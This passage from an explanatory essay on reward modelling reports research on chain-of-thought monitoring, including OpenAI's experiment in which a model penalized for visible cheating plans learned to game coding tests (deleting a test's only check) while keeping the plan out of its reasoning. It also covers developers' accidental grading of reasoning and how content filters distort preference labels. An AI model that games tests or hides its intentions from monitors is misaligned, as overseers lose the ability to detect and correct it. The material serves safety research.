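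In Lang and colleagues' theory, an agent learned to hide errors because raters couldn't see its work. With reasoning models, developers hide the reasoning from the grader so that it stays informative to whoever checks it for misbehavior, usually a second language model called a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

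### Why developers hide the reasoning

Suppose a model has to write code that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, for an average of 0.3. The model can also cheat by rewriting the tests, which always earns 1. If the grader sees only the result, a model that writes "I'll rewrite the tests" in its reasoning earns the same as one that cheats without mentioning it, so the reward doesn't favor hiding the plan.

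Now suppose the developer deducts 1 point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. Open cheating then earns 0, less than an honest attempt, so the penalty discourages it. But cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning still earns 1. If the model ever finds that strategy, training will favor it, and the developer will lose the evidence that made cheating easy to detect.

Hiding the reasoning also prevents the grader from telling whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or luck. For this reason, *Judge Before Answer* (2025), which trains models to notice false premises in questions, grades the reasoning too. Its reward includes a score from a language model that checks whether the reasoning is coherent and relevant and supports the answer.

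### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the effects of penalizing a model for its reasoning. The model, in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, received partly finished programs and had to make all their tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files.

The researchers first used GPT-4o only to monitor the training. It read the reasoning, actions and final output of the model being trained, and flagged attempts to get around the tests. The model being trained found two tricks that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them. A monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions, partly because the model often wrote its plan there. In one published example, it wrote that it could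 skip every test by adding a short function to a configuration file, then did so.

In the second stage, the researchers lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The penalized model completed more tasks honestly than an unpenalized one and cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating. In one example, the model's reasoning covers how a counter in the program should behave and ends with a plan to fix the code or adapt the test. The model then deleted the test's only check, so the test would pass whatever the program did.

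Anyone who looked at that edit could see the problem. The monitor missed it because the researchers gave it only the reasoning at this stage, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The experiment shows that a model can learn to keep a plan out of its reasoning, but not that it can hide the result from someone who checks its actions. Checking actions gets harder as the amount of work grows, and OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code.

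OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. It said light pressure might make models more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. Unrestricted reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want to show its users, so OpenAI suggested showing them a version summarized or cleaned up by a separate model instead.

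### Grading only the answer still affects the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning from the grader doesn't shield it from training. The policy writes its reasoning and answer as one sequence of tokens, and the usual algorithms apply the grade to the whole sequence. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a typical method. They sample eight attempts at each task and compare each attempt's reward R with the average of the eight. Each attempt then changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

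(R − average R) × Σ_t ∇_θ log π(z_t | q, z_1, …, z_(t−1)).

Here q is the task and z_t is the attempt's t-th token, in either the reasoning or the answer. The symbol ∇_θ stands for the change in parameters that most increases the token's log probability. If four attempts earn 1 and four earn 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes every token of the four successful attempts more probable, including any reasoning that did not contribute to the success.

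The reasoning can also change because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. If training teaches the model to leave something out of its answers, the model may also leave it out of its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt credit this explanation to Drori and colleagues' *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025). They also cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), who report that the effect can spread to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

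Yan and Hewitt's own experiment tests what happens when the reward favors something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained three open models on three tasks:

- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward.
- In the judging task, the model compared a response from Google's Gemini with one from Anthropic's Claude that people liked equally, and earned more for favoring Gemini.
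- In the coding task, a program earned a reward if it passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

The researchers also trained control models with correct rewards. The monitor, a language model named GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the reasoning but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the attempts in which a model did what the faulty reward favored. In the length task, some answers were three times as long as the limit allowed, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

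To measure how well the monitor distinguished the two groups of models, Yan and Hewitt multiplied the share of wrongly trained models' attempts that it flagged by the share of control models' attempts that it did not flag. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged half the attempts at random would score 0.25. The table shows their results averaged over the three models, and its last column shows the effect of a remedy they tried.

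| Task | Answers with the wrongly rewarded behavior | Monitor's score | Monitor's score after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The word "degrades" in the paper's title is a little strong, since according to the abstract, monitorability "remains low" as cheating increases. A model can write too much or prefer Gemini without planning to. The reasoning may have played no part in these habits, so their absence from it isn't necessarily evidence of concealment. A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something to find, such as a draft of the program or a long list of topics to cover.

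A direct conflict between prompt and reward wasn't necessary either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor's average score on the length task was 0.23. The score fell for two models and rose for the third, which listed more topics for the answer in its reasoning.

As a remedy, the researchers gave a language model answers from the first training run with their rewards, and had it propose descriptions of what the reward favored. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. Then they trained the original model again, including the description in the prompt for half of the attempts but removing it when they updated the model. The monitor now flagged 85% of the attempts it should have, and the reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still did what the faulty reward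 favored 79% of the time, down from 87%. In the judging task, the monitor also wrongly flagged many control models, because their reasoning now described a correct reward in suspicious terms.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether another model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

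In the main 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning came to matter less on 19 of the 40 tasks and became less sufficient for the other model on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The grader rewarded correct answers, and the model could produce them without making its reasoning useful.

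Yu and colleagues improved both measures by first training on a few good examples of reasoning, or by adding the measures to the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) propose a separate stage after ordinary training that increases the mutual information between reasoning and answer, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The stage restored most or all of what the monitor had lost in three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. They see it as an addition to protecting the reasoning from direct pressure.

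*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does grade the reasoning, but it rewards the model for disclosing what influenced its answer. The researchers add something to the prompt that pushes the model toward a particular outcome. One call to a language model checks whether the answer matches that outcome without seeing the reasoning, and another checks whether the reasoning discloses the influence without seeing the answer. The model earns 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is. A model that follows the influence therefore scores higher if it discloses it. But following and disclosing the influence also scores higher than ignoring it, so this reward could make a model easier to influence as well as more open about it.

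### Anthropic's error in 8% of episodes

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task. The error was limited to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

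In some cases, preference models also received the reasoning. If those models had learned only from comparisons of final answers, they were scoring a kind of text that no rater had judged.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and performance didn't suffer. This is evidence that the model wasn't using the exact wording as a code, but a model could pass the test and still leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic writes that it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a full and accurate picture of how it reasons.

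*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, criticizes the company for repeatedly letting graders see its models' reasoning. It points to an earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

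Redwood argues that someone could probably have found the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 would contain it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have found the smaller error no more than about 1% of the time. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation.

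Despite its criticism, Redwood praises Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the model's reasoning, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. In the same article, Redwood applauds OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own models' reasoning free of such pressure.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In May, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made the same kind of mistake. The mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI discovered it with a new automated system that scanned past training runs for graders with access to the reasoning.

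OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which Redwood wrote after OpenAI shared a draft with it, describes the evidence. OpenAI first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read the reasoning and had slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the reward.

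OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, which comes from a set of tests that it partly released to other researchers in April. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which graders deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, without changing the properties the researchers measured.

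Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The rest of his concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, differences in prompt wording might make two graders disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect caused by access to the reasoning.

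For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood imagines that the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and that the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI staff told him they thought his scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

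Even a small share of a very large training run can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the reasoning would have affected the scores for 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks that is more than almost any published study of the problem has used. OpenAI's experiments partly address this point, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear after much less training.

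The review's credibility also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it hasn't shared. Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Redwood and OpenAI agree that the accident probably did little damage. Redwood warns against focusing too much on preventing such accidents, because grading the answers may affect the reasoning more than the accidents do. Training on text from earlier models could also pass on their unreliable reasoning. In the earlier article, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood similarly guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning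 and answer, so training on one affects the other.

Since the accident, OpenAI has kept its policy of trying not to let graders score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It says it is working on better internal processes to prevent further mistakes.

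## What the cases share, and how each mismatch biases the reward

In all eight cases, training treats the rater's choice as a judgment of whatever text the developers stored with it. The table compares where the text came from, what happened to it, what the developers stored and what they deployed. "Not stated" means the developers have not published an answer.

| Case | What produced the text | What happened before the rater saw it | Text stored with the label | What the developers deployed |
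|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and Llama | Fine-tuned models, several variants for Llama | Not stated, probably nothing | Prompt and responses, plus raters' edits for Llama 3 | Models that other companies build into products |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Pretrained GPT-2, then versions in training | Software redrew samples without a suitable full stop and cut the rest | The cut text | Code and a smaller model |
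| Anthropic, 2022 | Context-distilled model, then RLHF models | Software picked the best of several samples for part of the data | Full responses, some edited by raters | The policy without selection, in tests |
| Sparrow | Chinchilla with a prompt, then versions of Sparrow | A chat window showed quoted evidence and probably hid search queries; reranking not stated | Query, evidence and reply as plain text | A research system that picked the best of eight replies |
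| BlenderBot 3 | Fine-tuned model with search and memory | A filter replaced flagged replies with stock messages | Not stated, probably the displayed message | The same system, later with a new model and filter |
| ChatGPT | The whole product | Routing, tools, moderation and formatting | Not stated | The product, which changes often |
| Software installation | An agent that runs commands | The display showed only a log | Everything the agent did, by assumption | Nothing, since the example is theoretical |
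| Reasoning models | A policy that writes reasoning and an answer | Developers usually removed the reasoning | Not stated, but the grade also changes the reasoning | A model that may show users only a summary of its reasoning |

Raters judged a pretrained model in only two cases, OpenAI's 2019 experiments and the early work on Sparrow. They judged a whole product in two others, BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT. Both products had a lot of software between the model and the screen, but Meta and OpenAI have not published which text they stored with the ratings. Coyne finds a similar gap in technical reports generally, where developers often give only some of their reasons, or none, for how they chose, instructed and checked raters.

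Under concealment, raters reward a policy for looking good in the part of its work they can see, as with the agent that hid its installation errors. Selection and alteration bias the reward differently.

### Choosing which texts to show

Let P be the probability that raters prefer response A to response B. Suppose the developers keep a share k_A of the comparisons that A wins and a share k_B of those that B wins. In the data they keep, the odds of A over B are

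P/(1 − P) × k_A/k_B.

A reward model that fits this data well therefore learns a score difference of

r(A) − r(B) + ln(k_A/k_B).

If software picks the texts before anyone rates them, k_A equals k_B and the extra term is zero. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time. A wins about 750 to 250 if the software shows the pair 1,000 times, and about 15 to 5 if it shows the pair 20 times, so the odds are three to one either way. This holds even if a reward model picks the texts, because the rater still chooses freely between them.

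Anthropic's use of best-of-16 sampling didn't distort the comparisons its raters saw. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models on held-out comparisons, including some from best-of-n sampling. The models trained only on helpfulness data predicted very accurately how often raters would prefer one response to another.

The derivation assumes that the reward model can represent the raters' scores exactly. If it can't, it will fit common pairs better than rare ones, and selection then affects the result. The derivation also assumes that raters judge a pair the same way whatever else they have read that day.

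The comparisons contain no information about a response C that raters never see. C's score could be 3 points too high without raising the training loss. The reward model can only estimate the score from C's resemblance to other texts, and reinforcement learning then amplifies any mistake.

When Bai and colleagues scored replies to red-teaming prompts from one of Anthropic's early policies, the harmlessness scores were at the very top of the range in their comparison data, where there were few examples, while the policy's helpfulness scores stayed well within the range for helpfulness data. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness, which is why some policies were so quick to recommend therapy. They partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

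A reward model's guesses about unfamiliar text can also be good enough to improve a policy. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons used text from models with 52 billion parameters, so the reward models were trained on very little text from smaller models. Training smaller policies was less stable, but policies more than fifty times smaller still improved.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons why their reward models were less accurate at comparing good responses: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data has few of them, and two good responses usually have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons of good responses would fix the shortage, but similar responses would still be hard to rank.

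### Choosing which labels to keep

The extra term is not zero if developers decide which comparisons to keep after seeing the rater's choice, as Anthropic did when it dropped weak preferences. In the earlier example with 100 people, that rule keeps 45 of A's 67 wins (67%) and 15 of B's 33 (45%), so the extra term is ln(0.67/0.45), or about 0.39. This raises the score difference from 0.71 to 1.10.

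Meta's rule for Llama 2 was more extreme, because it discarded every comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the remaining comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response, raters always preferred the safe one, so the formula gives an infinite score difference. Real training stops well before that, but the data puts no limit on the difference.

Whether dropping weak preferences exaggerates a difference depends on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares two formulas from statistics. In one, the Rao-Kupper model, people call a tie when the difference they notice is below some threshold α. If the true score difference is d, A clearly wins with probability σ(d − α) and B with probability σ(−d − α). With d = 0.7 and α = 1, A clearly wins 43% of the time, B 15%, and the rest are ties. A reward model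 trained only on the clear wins would estimate the difference as 1.0 instead of 0.7.

Davidson's model defines scores so that the odds between clear wins are e^d. Ties take probability from both sides without changing those odds, so dropping them is harmless. The Rao-Kupper model seems closer to Anthropic's procedure, in which raters used a graded scale and chose a button near the middle when they saw little difference. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping the ties and using a formula that includes them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* reports benefits from doing so, but also calls for human-labeled datasets that record ties, which would allow a better test.

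There is also evidence for dropping labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted comparisons from Anthropic's dataset by their loss, which is low when the reward model agrees with the rater. A policy trained with a reward model that learned from only the low-loss half did better than one trained with a reward model that learned from all the comparisons. This method selects comparisons by their labels, so it should exaggerate differences.

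Careless labels have the opposite effect. If 90% of careful raters prefer A, but raters reverse a quarter of all labels by mistake, A wins only 70% of comparisons and the score difference shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. Dropping doubtful labels may restore some of that difference. It can also remove sincere choices that the reward model rates as unlikely, because mistaken and sincere labels look the same in the stored data.

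*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favors difficult pairs instead, judging difficulty by the gap between the two responses' scores. Reward models trained on these pairs often did about as well as ones trained on the full dataset, with far fewer examples. The two results are hard to reconcile, but a pair can be difficult because the responses are close in quality or because the label is wrong, and the better method may depend on how many pairs of each kind a dataset has.

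### A filter that replaces harmful replies

One example of alteration is a policy that answers a dangerous request with either an unhelpful reply, which raters value at −0.5, or a harmful one, which they value at −3. If raters saw both, they would prefer the harmful reply only σ(−2.5), or 8%, of the time.

Now suppose a filter replaces every harmful reply with a stock refusal, which raters value at 0. They choose the refusal over the unhelpful reply with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If the developers store these labels with the raw samples, they record the harmful text as beating the unhelpful reply 62% of the time, even though no rater has read the harmful text.

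A filter that catches 90% of harmful replies gives

0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 8% ≈ 57%.

The table shows other catch rates. The third column is the score difference a reward model would learn, and the last is the real difference to users while the filter is running. A positive number favors the harmful text.

| Harmful replies caught | Harmful text wins | Learned difference | Real difference to users |
|---|---|---|---|
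| 0% | 8% | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 51% | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 57% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 100% | 62% | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The labels rank the two texts correctly only if the filter catches less than about 78% of harmful replies, so a better filter makes the labels worse for training the policy. More comparisons don't help, because they only bring the figure closer to 57%. At β = 0.1 and a 90% catch rate, the best policy's odds of writing the harmful text rather than the unhelpful one are about 15 times the reference model's. With accurate labels, they would be about 70 billion times lower.

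As in the theory by Lang and colleagues, the reward model learns the value of what raters saw rather than what the policy did. A classifier usually labels the same text the same way, so if the reward model can distinguish the harmful texts that the filter catches from those it misses, it will score the caught texts at 0 and the missed ones at −3. The policy then learns to write harmful text that the filter catches. The 57% applies if the reward model can't distinguish the two groups.

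Suppose the developers store the labels with the displayed text instead. Every label is now correct. The refusal beats the unhelpful reply 62% of the time, and a harmful reply that gets past the filter loses 92% of the time. But of every 1,000 harmful replies, the data contains only the 100 that the filter missed, and these may be unusual because it missed them. The reward model has to extrapolate to the other 900, as it does with any text that selection keeps from raters. Its scores may be accurate if the blatant replies that the filter catches resemble the subtle ones it misses. If the filter catches everything, the data contains no harmful replies.

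Storing the displayed text also teaches the reward model that the stock refusal is better than an unhelpful reply. The refusal is better when the request is dangerous, but the policy may start refusing harmless requests too, as one of Meta's models did when the company's researchers added stock replies to the training data.

### Rating the policy or the system

With a 90% filter, users who ask the dangerous question get the refusal nine times in ten and the harmful text one time in ten. The harmful sample is therefore worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 to them, compared with −0.5 for the unhelpful reply, so labels that favor the harmful sample are correct for the filtered system. But the policy learns from those labels to produce the harmful sample, which is worth −3 if someone removes the filter.

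Ratings of the whole system can be wrong even for that system. At catch rates between about 78% and 83%, the labels favor the harmful text although it is worse for users. At 80%, for example, the harmful text wins 51% of comparisons even though its value to users is −0.6. The labels understate the damage from the replies that get through because each comparison counts as one choice, however bad the losing text was.

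The filter must also be running nearly all the time. If it is missing from a share p of uses, the harmful sample is worth

(1 − p) × (−0.3) + p × (−3) = −0.3 − 2.7p,

which falls below −0.5 once p exceeds about 7%. Anyone who downloads Llama's weights can run the model without Meta's safety classifier, so that share could easily be higher for an open model. For a hosted product, users who learn to phrase requests in ways the filter misses have a similar effect, because they lower its catch rate.

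These numbers support rating the policy directly when other people can change the software around it. Filters and system prompts may change within days, while the policy keeps what it learned. Direct ratings also show which part of the system caused an error.

On the other hand, users never interact with the policy on its own. Raters who see only its raw text can't discover that the filter blocks harmless questions or that a search tool returns poor results. A policy trained without the other parts may duplicate what they do, for example by adding a warning that the interface already displays. Showing raters raw text also exposes them to harmful material, which is why DeepMind collected less data on some of Sparrow's rules.

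The conflict is smaller if the policy can refuse well by itself. Suppose its own refusal is worth 0, the same as the filter's. Raters then favor that refusal over the harmful text with or without the filter, but the filter makes the preference much weaker. The refusal wins 95% of comparisons when raters see the raw texts, but only 55% with a 90% filter and labels stored with the raw samples. Ratings of the system's output are therefore most dangerous when the policy's alternative to a harmful reply is worse than the stock refusal.

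Developers can also collect both kinds. Coyne recommends dividing a rater's task into separate dimensions, with raters and instructions suited to each, instead of looking for one procedure that covers everything. A rater asked whether "the system should not be able to produce this output" judges the system's limits, while a rater asked "which best fits company policy?" judges a text from the designers' point of view. Coyne gives these as examples of different roles for raters, but they also show that the wording of a question can lead two people to judge different things about the same refusal.

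### What each remedy fixes

The easiest remedy is probably to save the raw sample, the displayed text and a note of what the software changed. The developers can then attach each label to the text the rater read. They can also count how often the filter fired and see which replies it blocked, though those replies will still have no labels.

Rating some raw samples separately supplies the missing labels, and a few may be enough when the difference between responses is large. In the example, if ten people compared the raw harmful text with the unhelpful reply, a majority would choose the unhelpful one more than 99.9% of the time. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea for concealed work, combining a few expensive judgments of everything the agent did with many cheap judgments of what it displays. Rating raw samples still requires someone to read the harmful ones, and it doesn't show how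 well the whole product works.

A penalty for filtered samples needs no extra ratings. Researchers have studied it mainly in control tasks such as driving and flying, where a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) consider either punishing the original action or giving it the reward earned by its replacement. The second option corresponds to storing a label for the refusal with the harmful text it replaced. They write that unsafe actions can then become part of the best policy, which does no harm as long as the shield stays on.

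One of their examples is a controller for a 100-liter water tank. Once opened, the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 liters a second can flow in, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 liters. If the agent gets credit when the shield keeps the valve closed, it never has to learn this limit. Without the shield, it might open the valve at 95 liters and overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even punishing the agent doesn't guarantee a safe policy, so the shield has to stay on either way.

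Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways to learn from a replaced action:

- Credit the original action with the replacement's reward.
- Do the same, but subtract a penalty.
- Credit the replacement action with its own reward.
- Use both the penalized original and the replacement.

In experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone, adding a penalty whenever the safety check replaced the agent's action improved training. The paper also points out that learning from the replacement action suits some algorithms poorly, because the agent's current policy didn't choose it. The same objection applies to a language model trained on stock refusals that it didn't write.

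Newer work still changes the training as well as the actions. *RECREG* (2026) replaces unsafe actions and also makes the agent's estimates of future reward account for safety. According to the paper, an earlier method, Recovery RL, trains the agent only to maximize reward with the replacements in place. None of these experiments used language models, and judging whether a paragraph is harmful is much less exact than checking the water level in a tank.

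In the filter example, the developers could store labels with the displayed text and give every filtered sample a fixed score of −3 during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's fixed score of −1 for samples without a full stop worked the same way. The raters' labels then cover the harmful replies that the filter misses, and the penalty covers the ones it catches. Each time the policy then gives the unhelpful reply instead of the harmful one, users are 0.2 points worse off if the filter works and 2.5 points better off if it fails.

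The penalty also punishes the policy for the filter's mistakes. If the filter always blocks a good answer about how to kill a Linux process, that answer scores −3 and the policy learns to give an unhelpful reply instead. Users are then worse off than with the stock refusal, and fixing the filter later won't restore the good answer. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) likewise notes that a shield with errors can exclude the best safe action.

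A filter can avoid much of this by choosing among several of the policy's own replies, as LaMDA's did. Alshiekh and colleagues propose a similar method for shields, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. Because the filter selects replies instead of altering them, only the blocked replies go unrated.

Training the reward model on fresh samples from the current policy means it has to extrapolate less, because the samples resemble the text it will soon score. But if raters see those samples through the same filter and the developers store the labels with the raw text, each new batch repeats the error.

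*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes two methods for bringing preference data closer to the policy. Statistical rejection sampling (RSO) uses a reward model to select pairs that resemble what the best policy would produce. RS-DPO generates several responses from the supervised policy and selects pairs by the gap between their reward scores. Both depend on the existing reward model. If altered text has trained that model to score harmful replies above unhelpful ones, it will select more harmful replies.

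Developers can also correct a bias by adding examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traced reward models' biases to features that were more common in preferred responses, then added pairs in which the response with the feature loses. Developers could do the same for a filter by adding pairs in which the blocked text loses to an unhelpful reply. This works only for biases the developers already know about, and the new labels reflect their judgment rather than a rater's.

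### Whether the labels are preferences at all

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to record, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. The paper draws on sixty years of research on surveys showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Some raters in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that use scores out of 100, scored the same or similar text more than once. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave 0 to a reworded version.

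How common this is depends on the measure. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs, but only 20% of all pairs differed by that much. The raters who contributed most of the pairs must therefore have been much more consistent than the median rater. PluriHarms had three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, and ratings within these pairs differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

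Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored identical text inconsistently. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of the cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. They selected only cases where the scores differed, so these percentages apply to inconsistent labels, not to labels in general.

Labels without a preference behind them do less damage than alteration if they are random, because they only weaken the learned preference, whereas labels attached to the wrong text can reverse it. Suppose 30% of raters toss a coin. In the example without a filter, the harmful text then wins 20% of the time instead of 8%, and the learned difference shrinks from 2.5 to 1.4, but the order stays correct. With the 90% filter, the harmful text still wins 55% of the time.

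Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency isn't random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain some of this, because a person who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Choosing consistent raters would then favor severe ones even if they had thought no harder, and it is also another way of selecting on the label. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

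Their evidence also comes from scores, while most RLHF uses comparisons. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still easily choose between a greeting and an insult shown side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons are sometimes easier, and that many choices between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences. They worry more about questions of value, such as whether a reply on politics is neutral. Those are also the subjects where a rater who sees a stock refusal has to decide whether refusing was right.

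To detect unstable labels, Ghafouri and colleagues want datasets to include repeated items, reworded items, random ordering, and information about each rater with several questions on the same value. Most widely used datasets lack the repeated items, and they suggest starting with a small subset to keep costs down. Their list is about raters, so a dataset could include everything on it and still store a label with text that a filter had replaced.
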